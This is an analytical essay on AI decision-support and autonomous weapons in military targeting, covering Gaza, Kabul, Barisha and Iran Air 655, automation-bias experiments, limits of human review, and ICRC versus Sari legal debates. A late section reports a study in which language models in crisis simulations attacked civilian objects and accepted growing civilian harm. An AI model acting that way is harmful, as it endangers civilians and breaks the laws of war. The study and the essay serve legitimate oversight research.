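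In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. Microsoft's own review found evidence for parts of the report, and in September the company cut off the unit's access to some of its services. This confirmed mass surveillance through a source outside the military, but it did not establish that Lavender used the recordings.

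A documentary about the campaign followed in September 2026, titled *NAZA* after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, present their film as evidence that the killing of civilians was calculated and intentional. It draws on 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). That is four times as many as in the 2024 investigation. However, the film is not fully independent support for the earlier claims, because Yuval Abraham reported both and some of the same people may appear in each.

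Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an account in which the army's chief of staff told the cabinet, 48 hours into the war, that he did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November 2023 the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, nearly 430 a day. Ben Daniel argues that at that pace a human signature on each strike reveals very little about who is being killed. The figures fit the officers' accounts of constant pressure for more targets, but they cover every kind of target, so they do not show how many came from Lavender.

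Israel also used AI against individuals in the 2026 war with Iran. Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) about a classified platform that searches hacked street cameras, payment systems and other data for clues to Iranian leaders' lives and movements. A famous general is much easier to identify than a junior fighter in Gaza, and his rank establishes his legal status, so the main difficulty is finding him. A civilian minister may be equally easy to identify, but his office alone does not make him a lawful target. ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield* adds that the IDF has begun using AI agents in classified systems to carry out complex tasks independently. Neither account gives an error rate, and the 90% figure from 2023 is still the only one published for Lavender.

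### Kabul, August 2021

Analysts can also mistake a civilian for a fighter even after watching him for a whole day. On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, an Islamic State bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. Three days later, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a family's courtyard. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine relatives, seven of them children.

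Intelligence reports had warned of another attack and mentioned a white Corolla. That morning the Americans saw one stop at a house they associated with Islamic State, and they followed the car for about eight hours. They watched men handle a bag and load containers into the car, and thought they were preparing a bomb. Reporters from the New York Times later found that the driver, Ahmadi, had collected a laptop, driven colleagues around the city and filled containers with water to take home.

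Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, presented the official review's findings in November 2021. He found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence. He attributed the strike to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. He thought the intelligence had probably been sound and the mistake was linking it to a particular house. The Americans never tracked the Corolla they were looking for.

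The drone crews kept the same car in view through a crowded city and knew exactly where it was when they fired. Long observation helps only to avoid losing an object, and cannot correct a false identity that somebody assigned at the start. In this case, it also gave the staff eight hours of ordinary behaviour, which they misread.

Small errors in interpreting each action can compound into a large one. Suppose the odds that this driver was a bomber were 1 to 1,000, and the staff saw eight ambiguous actions, such as carrying a bag. If they treated each action as three times as likely to come from a bomber as from anyone else, they would reach a probability of about 87% (3⁸ = 6,561, or odds of 6,561 to 1,000). If each action was really only 1.1 times as likely, the probability would be about 0.2%. The calculation also treats the eight actions as independent evidence, but once the first few have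 convinced the staff that they are watching a bomber, that belief affects how they interpret the rest.

To counter confirmation bias, Said recommended procedures such as assigning someone in the strike cell to challenge the assessment. He also wanted staff to share information better and to review how they check for civilians before a strike. The footage showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the strike, although he thought the child was easy to miss in real time.

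The Pentagon conducted the review itself and kept the full report classified, so outsiders cannot assess its legal conclusion. Whether the mistake was lawful depends on what else the staff could have checked in eight hours and how imminent they reasonably believed the attack to be. The Pentagon decided in December 2021 not to punish anyone.

### Barisha, October 2019

American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha, and most of their surveillance was trained on it. Project Maven's recognition software apparently worked correctly, detecting a vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, through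 Katrina Manson's book.

A Syrian man named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he was in the vehicle, about 300 metres from the raid, with two friends who were driving him home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After an NPR investigation, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

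A vehicle near the compound that night could have carried Islamic State reinforcements, so a commander with troops on the ground had good reason to want to know about it. But the detection would have been correct whether the passengers were fighters or farm workers. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was in judging whether the passengers were fighters or civilians, which the commander had to infer from the vehicle's behaviour and its distance from the raid.

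Maven may also have changed what the commander had to decide. Without the alert, the vehicle might have passed unnoticed. That would have been dangerous if it was carrying fighters, but otherwise it would have saved two lives. Faster detection gives troops more objects to judge, but not necessarily more time or evidence. The public accounts do not establish how long the commander had, whether anyone saw weapons, or what the Americans knew about the passengers before they fired.

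## What human review catches and what it misses

Armed forces that use decision-support systems often answer worries about error by pointing out that a person approves every strike. This protects against error only when that person can recognise a bad proposal and stop it.

A reviewer needs enough time to examine the software's proposal and information that the software did not use. Suppose the software proposes a farmhouse as a target because a suspect's phone has spent three nights there. An analyst who can see only the phone data will probably agree, even after an hour. An analyst who can also open this morning's drone footage may notice within a minute that patients are queuing outside.

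Reviewers also need the right skills, because a lawyer who knows the rules on military objectives may be unable to tell a launcher from a crane in a thermal image. Finally, reviewers need the authority to refuse. If they must justify every refusal to a senior officer but never an approval, they have a reason to approve doubtful cases.

### Ten minutes per proposal

Consider an invented command in which software proposes 1,000 targets a day and 20 reviewers work eight-hour shifts. If they take no breaks, the time for each proposal is:

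20 × 8 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 9.6 minutes

There seems to be no published figure for how long it takes to vet the intelligence behind a target. This estimate assumes 5 minutes to read the target folder, 10 to compare new and old images of the site, 10 to trace where each piece of intelligence came from, and 5 to search the no-strike list and public maps. At 30 minutes per proposal, the 20 reviewers could vet 320 a day. Vetting all 1,000 in a day would take 63 reviewers.

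The command could give every proposal about ten minutes. If 50 of the 1,000 are wrong and a short review catches 40% of those, reviewers stop 20 and approve 30. Or reviewers could spend three minutes on each proposal and use the remaining 6,600 minutes for 220 full reviews. If the quick look sends 35 of the 50 wrong proposals to full review, and full review catches 90% of them, reviewers stop about 31. But if the quick look is no better than chance, only about 11 of the wrong proposals reach full review and reviewers stop about 10, fewer than if the command had divided the time equally.

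*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a general work on AI oversight, describes case-by-case approval as the strongest form of human control, but says it becomes rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Military volumes may rise much further. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports a Pentagon ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, twenty reviewers would have 72 seconds for each target, and half-hour reviews would require 500 people working at once.

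### Experiments on trust in the machine

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice from a machine. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice about military aircraft. Participants learned to distinguish their own country's aircraft from an enemy's and practised five times with feedback. They then identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers, they received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser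 was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete beginners distrust AI somewhat, while people who know a little trust it too much. However, these rates include both good and bad advice, and changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong.

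Most participants were also poor at the task. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, and guessing would give 2.5. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to accept advice from a system described as well tested. Skill did seem to make people more independent. Those who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every one wrong.

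In 2025, three years after that survey, the same researchers and a colleague ran the test at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. It focuses on the easier trials, in which participants could check the answer against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of these trials and civilians in 9.0%. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong AI advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

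That is encouraging, but it does not establish that military training made the difference. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and the civilians 52%, so the cadets may have had better reason to trust their own judgment. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are only a rough measure of skill. The cadets also took the test in 2025, when AI was more familiar than in 2022, when the civilians took it.

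Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make under-trust much more common than over-trust. This figure is probably inflated. The researchers say they looked at cases where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of trials suggests that they also counted cases where it agreed. The 702 civilians each had five easier trials, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should be about 1,560 trials with AI advice in total, close to the 1,592 they counted. If so, participants who were right from the start and stayed right when the AI agreed would appear to have rejected correct advice.

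Trusting a warning system too little can also cause harm. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives the example of a drone pilot who ignores a valid jamming alert and loses the aircraft. In targeting, a reviewer might dismiss a correct warning that a building is a school, much as commanders reportedly bypassed database warnings before the Minab strike.

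Real reviewers may be more prone to automation bias than these participants, who had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. A reviewer in a targeting cell usually sees the machine's proposal first. The advice in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, and people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate, according to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera cited by Kahn and colleagues.

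A more accurate system can bring a smaller benefit than its designers expect, because reviewers may relax and catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose software makes 100 errors in 1,000 proposals and alert reviewers catch 60% of them, so 40 get through. A better version makes only 20 errors in 1,000 proposals, but the reviewers now catch only 20% of them, so 16 get through. The software's errors fell by 80%, but wrong approvals fell by only 60%.

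### Confidence labels and explanations

Cadets in the West Point experiment changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5%) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, but the adviser was equally likely to be wrong in both cases, so following the label did not make cadets more accurate. A confidence display can influence reviewers whether or not its scores are reliable.

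Showing several possible answers does not remove the problem either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a non-military study, seeing an AI's two most likely answers gave people little help in correcting its mistakes. On 76 low-confidence questions that the AI had answered wrongly, the display raised human accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, a gain that could have been due to chance. On 46 that it had answered correctly, the gain was 17.4 points.

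The difference did not appear when participants answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answer. A targeting cell could try this by asking an analyst whether a wall separates two buildings, or how many entrances there are, before showing them the label "naval barracks".

Explanations can also increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or mentally demanding, particularly among people who know little about AI, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. The designs that work best prompt users to verify the output themselves. Some systems do this by making users pause and think before they decide, but *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* notes that most of the studies took place in low-risk settings. AI can mislead experts too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists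 became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer.

### Iran Air 655, July 1988

People can also misread correct data. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. Seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot it down and killed all 290 people on board.

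The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the minutes before the shootdown from the data tapes of the USS Vincennes's Aegis combat system. The airliner climbed continuously, stayed inside its assigned air corridor and transmitted a civilian transponder code. The ship's crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

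The F-14 label probably came from a real signal that an operator linked to the wrong aircraft. The ship's identification supervisor selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas. But his transponder reader stayed pointed at the airfield until he moved it by hand, and the investigators thought it had picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He also checked the airline timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes late. One officer told the captain that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain raised his hand in acknowledgment, but the identification did not change.

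As the airliner came within about 15 nautical miles, a petty officer began calling out falling altitudes. The ship's own data showed the opposite.

| Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | What crew members reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10,000 | 10,000, in a radio warning |
| 12 | 12,370 | A drop of 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10 (missile launch) | 12,950 | Between 6,000 and 10,000 |
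| 8 (impact) | 13,500 | About 7,000 to 7,800 |

The investigators could not fully explain the reports. The petty officer may have confused altitude with distance, which was falling. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who expects an attack unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit that expectation. Some of the crew's memories were wrong in another way. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

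The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats and a jammed gun. The large screen in front of him could not show altitude. His air-warfare adviser had the correct altitude on his own console but did not look at it. The adviser was experienced and had served on the ship for five years, but he testified that he had trusted the people making the reports.

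The captain of the USS Sides, about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft to be no threat. He considered its path relative to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, previous flights and the absence of radar emissions. Two of his crew thought it was carrying pilgrims. They had an easier decision because the airliner was not heading towards them.

Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, stating that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected its answer. The official investigation contradicts this. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type. It supplied measurements that the crew had to interpret.

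American commanders disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crowe doubted that a correct report would have settled the issue, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. The lead investigator concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data. All three still considered the captain's decision reasonable given what his crew had told him.

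### The dispute over speed

Critics of AI-assisted targeting argue that reviewers now approve too many targets too quickly. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, including representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch.

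Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that AI decision-support systems have received too little attention compared with autonomous weapons. Woodcock and Dorsey explain how a person can remain formally in charge while losing influence. The software produces more proposals in less time, and its interface hides where the data came from, so reviewers increasingly approve results they cannot examine. They therefore defend "friction", the delays in a targeting process that give people time to doubt and verify.

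Their case relies partly on the pace of the war with Iran. They report about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, 2,000 of them generated by Grok, xAI's language model. That is about 52 targets an hour. With 26 reviewers on duty at all times, each target could have received half an hour of review, so the pace alone does not prove that the reviews were hurried.

The testimony about Lavender is more direct evidence. An Israeli officer described spending about 20 seconds on each suspect. Kahn and colleagues think such reports were probably wrong and, citing the Washington Post, attribute the problem to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, slower reviews would not have been enough, because reviewers would still have applied a standard that let doubtful names through. An article in *JUSTICE*, the magazine of an association of Jewish lawyers, says Israeli procedures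 include a later review by legal advisers, who check the facts as well as the law.

Military users see AI as a way to make up for having too few analysts. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left information unused because they lacked the people to process it. Some of that information could have shown that a target was wrong. Even critics accept part of this argument. The Dutch think tank HCSS wrote in a 2025 policy note that AI tools can sometimes help prevent violations of the law.

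The best figure Kahn and colleagues offer comes from research which found that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with about 20 people, performed comparably to a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. This saving helps with verification only if the command assigns some of the freed staff to checking. If preparation falls from 60 minutes to 10 per target, a command can use the other 50 minutes to check that target or to prepare five more.

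RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* supports parts of both positions. It attributes the Minab strike to human error in the form of faulty historical data. It also describes the pace of the American and Israeli strikes as new and apparently dependent on AI, and warns that technology may start to drive human decisions. It does not claim that analysts have used the time they saved to check more carefully, and no published measurement seems to show that they have. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* contrasts the promised gains in accuracy with reports from Gaza of harm and reliance on unverified output.

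Slower work would not solve every problem. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former target analyst who said that records on Iran went unreviewed for years in peacetime, despite a requirement to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. He said the analysts' leaders considered that level of maintenance acceptable.

The most useful figures would be how long reviewers spend on each proposal, what share they reject, and how often later evidence proves them right. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes questions for lawmakers to ask Pentagon officials about AI targeting and civilian protection, so Congress could be one way to get these figures.

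### Remedies

A second team can catch what the first one missed if it works from different evidence and does not see the first team's answer. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) warns that a flawed AI can lead several operators into the same error. The Vincennes had a similar problem without AI. Three other crew members supported the report that the aircraft was descending, but the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that view independently.

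The second team also needs its own staff. In the earlier example, a single team with about ten minutes per proposal caught 40% of errors. If the command splits that team in two, each half has about five minutes per proposal and might catch 25%. Even if their mistakes are independent, the two halves together catch only 44% (1 − 0.75²).

Another option is to assign someone to argue against each strike, as the US Air Force's inspector general recommended after the 2021 Kabul strike. There appears to be no published test of whether this reduces wrong strikes. Colleagues may stop listening to someone whose job is to object every time. On the Vincennes, an officer raised the right possibility to no effect. An objection would have more effect if it triggered a specific check. Crowe recommended that senior officers confirm important reports, especially those that change the assessment just before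 firing. On the Vincennes, that would have meant glancing at the adviser's console.

Commands can also measure how well their reviewers catch errors by inserting target proposals they know to be false. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. After Iran Air 655, the investigators suggested that some target drones in live missile exercises should imitate airliners, including their transponder codes.

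Suppose the command tests its reviewers by adding 20 false proposals a day for ten days, and they catch 80 of the 200. Their catch rate is about 40%, plus or minus seven percentage points. If they also rejected 200 real proposals that proved to be wrong, there were probably about 500 wrong ones, of which 300 got through. The test would take about 2% of the reviewers' time and might keep them more alert, since they would see errors more often. But the estimate is reliable only if the false proposals resemble the system's real mistakes. Reviewers who spot every lorry disguised as a launcher may still miss a school with an outdated record. The command would also need a reliable way to keep false proposals from reaching a weapon.

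Recording the reasons for a decision helps mainly afterwards. Officials first described Iran Air 655 as diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, but the ship's tapes disproved this. A log of approvals could also reveal weak review. If about 50 of every 1,000 proposals are wrong and reviewers refuse only five, they miss at least 90% of the errors.

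Spending one minute writing a reason would use about a tenth of the time available for each proposal, and tired reviewers may paste the same sentence into every entry. A useful entry includes the evidence and its date, such as "image from this morning shows the aerials still on the roof", so a supervisor can check the image.

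## When the weapon makes the final identification

With an autonomous weapon, people choose a type of target, an area and a period of time, and then launch. The weapon finds and strikes an object that matches, without anyone looking at that object first. When software only proposes a target, human reviewers see at least some evidence about the particular building or vehicle.

Suppose a commander launches such a weapon at noon against enemy rocket launchers in a valley. The commander knows that rocket launchers are military objectives and believes that few civilians live there. At 1.40 p.m. the weapon strikes an object that only its sensors are observing. The commander's knowledge at noon does not establish whether that object is a launcher, whether the enemy is still using it or who is standing beside it when the weapon strikes.

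Armed forces have used autonomous weapons for decades, mostly where they are unlikely to misidentify a target. The American Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, detects, tracks and fires at missiles approaching a ship. Little else over open sea flies at a ship that fast. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), an ICRC position paper, reports that autonomous weapons are usually used against missiles, radars and warships, in areas where there are generally no civilians, and with an operator who can intervene. The paper warns that armed forces are starting to loosen these limits.

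According to Sari, no deployed weapon can realistically carry out the whole targeting process alone, because it would need the computing power and intelligence access of a headquarters. The usual counterexample is the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made attack drone reportedly used in Libya in March 2020, which a UN panel described as having a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari points out that even if this description is right, it does not establish that the drone developed or legally validated its own targets. In practice, people define the target category and the weapon carries out the last steps.

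### The Harpy and the SPICE-250

Sari compares two configurations, each modelled on an Israeli weapon, to work out who performs each part of the duty to verify a target. The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. It destroys air-defence radars, and a crew can launch it without knowing where any radar is.

1. The Harpy flies to an area that the crew chose before launch and circles there, for up to about two and a half hours.
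2. Its sensor searches for radar emissions.
3. Its software compares each emission with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures.
4. If one matches, the weapon dives at the source.
5. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the weapon aborts the attack.

The SPICE-250, made by Rafael, is a guided munition that recognises targets in images from its sensor. Rafael says the weapon uses deep learning to learn the features of a target type before the strike. In standard use, the pilot selects the type and assigns a particular target to each weapon. If the weapon cannot find its assigned target, the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether it may attack another. Rafael has described automatic selection of a second target as a possible future addition.

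Sari therefore imagines a version with more autonomy. It searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery whose positions are unknown. It ranks the objects that match, divides the attack among them and tracks each chosen object until impact. The table compares the two versions using his four components of verification.

| Component | Modelled on the Harpy | Modelled on the SPICE-250 |
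|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The weapon searches for radar emissions | The weapon searches images for several types of object |
| Reliability assessment | The weapon compares each emission with its library, to a level of certainty that people set | The weapon compares each object with learned features, to a level of certainty that people set |
| Legal characterization | People decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives | People decide before launch which types are military objectives |
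| Individuation | The weapon picks out one emitter and strikes at once | The weapon chooses among several objects and tracks its choice until impact |

In both cases, people complete the legal characterization before launch, and the weapon does much of the remaining identification. The important difference is how much a successful match establishes about the object.

### How a correct match can hit the wrong target

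The Harpy directly detects the transmissions of an air-defence radar. A radar that is transmitting is performing its military function, while a wrecked radar or one in a museum does not transmit. A howitzer's shape is only indirect evidence of military use, because it shows what the object is but not whether the gun still works, which side holds it or whether its crew has surrendered.

Suppose the image-matching weapon finds 100 howitzers of the right model: 80 in enemy service, 10 wrecked, five in scrapyards or on war memorials, three captured by the attacker's own side, and two whose crews have surrendered. A perfect classifier would match all 100, including the 20 wrong targets, so better recognition could not reduce that number.

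If the same 100 objects were radars, a Harpy-type weapon would not detect the 15 that were wrecked or out of use. At most 85 would be transmitting, and five of those would be wrong targets, so the share of wrong targets would be about 6% instead of 20%.

Matching radar emissions has weaknesses too. An enemy can build a decoy that transmits like a radar, and both sides in a war may operate the same model. A crew can escape by switching its radar off. The emission also doesn't indicate who is nearby, so the weapon matches a radar beside a clinic as readily as one in an empty field.

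The image-matching weapon can also make an error after choosing correctly, because it has to track the chosen object until impact. Tracking software can lose its target or switch to another when similar objects are nearby. Sari's version confirms the match again before it strikes. This second check could catch a switch from a howitzer to a lorry, but not a switch to another howitzer parked against an inhabited house.

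If the weapon changed its own target profiles or certainty thresholds as it learned, it might attack a slightly different category of target from the one people had approved. In Sari's view, this blurs the line between applying a legal characterization and making a new one. The ICRC goes further, arguing that a weapon whose functioning changes after activation may be indiscriminate by nature because the user cannot predict what it will strike. Rafael describes learning that takes place before the strike, so this objection may not apply to the real SPICE-250.

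### When must the legal assessment happen?

The two sides disagree about whether people can complete the legal checks before launch. The ICRC holds that they must. The law addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and in the ICRC's view people may use machines for technical tasks but cannot delegate to them the judgment of whether an attack is lawful. Since an autonomous weapon selects its target without human intervention after activation, people have to make that judgment before activating it.

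The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. It compares this with a treaty on mines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment somebody lays the mine. The user must therefore assess every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, and allow for foreseeable changes.

The ICRC accepts that a weapon can make the final identification, but only under strict limits. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon, whereas a warship's status is much more stable. The ICRC would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature and prohibit those that target people. It would also limit how long and over how large an area the weapons may operate.

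A simple model shows why time and area matter. Suppose civilian vehicles that fit the weapon's profile enter the area at random, on average one every ten hours. The chance that none enters during a search of t hours is:

P(none) = e^(−t ÷ 10)

The chance is about 95% for a half-hour search and 78% for a search of two and a half hours. If the area is twice as large and twice as many such vehicles enter it, the chance for the longer search falls to 61%.

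Sari objects that no amount of preparation can complete the duty before launch. The duty applies to the particular object that the weapon will strike, and nobody knows which object that will be until the weapon selects it.

Sari argues that if people must make every legal determination themselves, and one of them can't be made until the weapon has found its target, then no autonomous weapon can be lawful. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept a conclusion of this kind. The ICRC and most states do not, so Sari thinks they should give up the claim that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine.

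In his view, the test should be how well the machine performs. Article 57 places the duty on people but does not specify what tools they may use to fulfil it. A weapon that holds fire whenever its confidence is too low in effect applies the rule on doubt. Damian Copeland, who has written on legal reviews of autonomous weapons, argues instead that words such as "doubt" and "recognise" refer to human thinking, so a state could require a person to apply those rules.

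Sari argues that if people could feasibly verify the target with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires them to take part, other things being equal. But he would let commanders leave verification entirely to the machine if it were reliable enough and the military benefit of using it outweighed the likely humanitarian harm.

Sari is right that nobody can examine an object before it appears. But the ICRC could reply that a user who establishes that everything able to trigger the weapon is a lawful target has covered whichever object it strikes. This may be realistic over a closed stretch of sea. In a valley with roads and farms, the user is closer to predicting what will trigger the weapon, and the prediction becomes less reliable the longer the weapon searches.

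The practical disagreement is therefore greatest over weapons that search for targets among civilians. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons only where civilians and civilian objects are absent. Sari would allow a weapon in a more complicated setting if it performed well enough there, an approach that relies much more on testing. The field results for image recognition give little reason to expect that a weapon tested in one place will perform as well in another.

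### Proportionality after launch

The proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Both the harm and the advantage depend on the particular target. A radar might stand in an empty field or 20 metres from a clinic. It might be the last one defending an airbase or one of thirty.

A commander who sends a weapon to find a radar on its own does not know which of these applies. Sari concludes that the proportionality rule applies only after the weapon has selected its target. The same is true of the duty to choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm.

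Article 57(3) may also apply when the weapon finds several suitable targets. It requires an attacker who can gain a similar military advantage from any of several objectives to choose the one where an attack is likely to endanger civilians least. A weapon that ranked howitzers only by how closely they matched its profile would not account for the danger to civilians.

Sari sees three ways to comply, each with a serious drawback.

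The weapon can send what its sensors have recorded to a person, who decides whether to continue. This slows the attack and requires a working radio link. Ukrainian forces use autonomous guidance partly because jamming cuts that link, so the person may be unreachable when a decision is needed. Even if the link works, the person needs enough time and independent information to judge the case.

The weapon itself could weigh the expected harm against the military advantage. Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI systems cannot make the contextual and value-based judgements this requires. A commander could simplify the task by setting a fixed limit on expected civilian deaths, but a limit that suits the last radar defending an airbase would be far too high if that radar were one of thirty.

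The weapon could be designed to disengage as soon as it detects a risk to civilians or civilian objects, so nobody would have to weigh that risk against the military advantage. This demands less of the technology but makes the weapon much less useful. Sari adds that avoiding all civilian objects would be harder than avoiding civilians, because most places where people fight have buildings, roads and power lines.

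Disengaging looks the most practical of these for now, because an unnecessary abort means only a missed target. But it works only if the weapon detects the civilians, who are among the smallest objects in an aerial image and are hidden from a camera when they are inside a house. Suppose the weapon selects 100 lawful targets, and 30 of them have civilians close by. If it detects the civilians in 70% of those cases and raises a false alarm in 10% of the others, it breaks off 28 attacks (21 + 7). It carries out the other 72, including nine near civilians, without anyone having weighed the risk to them.

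### Language models and legal distinctions

Automating these judgements would require evidence that machines can make the distinctions the law demands. Language models are an obvious candidate because they can work from a description of a whole situation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 chose targets in simulated conflicts.

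The models played the part of nations in 90 crisis simulations set in three regions, choosing actions from a catalogue over a series of turns. Drinkall measured how often they attacked civilian objects and, separately, their attacks on dual-use objects, which serve both civilians and armed forces. A strike on a dual-use object can be lawful, because a power station that supplies an army base as well as a town, for example, can be a military objective. Drinkall also scored the simulated civilian casualties that the models would accept.

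All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates ranging from 16.7% to 66.7%. The differences between models were large.

| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Average civilian-harm score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 3.47 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | 17.6 |

If each model took part in 30 of the 90 simulations, LLaMA made about 104 civilian strikes and Gemini 27. The average harm score across the models rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, so a short test at the start of a crisis would have understated the harm they did later.

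These results are a poor guide to how an autonomous weapon would behave. The models made strategic choices in a written scenario, so the test did not measure whether they could recognise an ambulance or notice that a headquarters had moved. They were also general-purpose models, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. All three date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates should not be applied to models from late 2026.

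The study shows that a model can fail at the legal distinction even when it doesn't have to interpret a blurred image. A test for Sari's purposes would have to combine image interpretation with the legal distinction. It could, for example, show a system the same lorry carrying shells and then evacuating patients, and measure how often the system changed its answer.

### The rules in December 2026

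American policy classifies weapons by who selects the target. The main document is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which Sari cites in its January 2023 edition. It distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which are intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many autonomous weapons also need senior officials' approval. Under these definitions, a SPICE-250 with an assigned target would probably be semi-autonomous. The same munition would be autonomous if its user let it search for any member of a category, so changing its settings could change its class.

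The UN expert group made a similar distinction in its text of 5 June 2026. The text covers a weapon that finds its own targets, even if people have defined the set of possible targets or their characteristics. It excludes a weapon if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". The first version of this exclusion entered the draft in March 2026.

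The word "group" could have created a large loophole, because a commander might call every howitzer in a province a group. The understanding that the chair put on record in September narrows the term to cases such as a particular enemy formation.

The June text does not settle the dispute over timing. It requires human judgement and control, but not constant direct control, and it calls for "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". That could mean that a person must make every legal assessment, as the ICRC believes, or that a person must answer for the assessment even if a machine does part of it, which is compatible with Sari's view.

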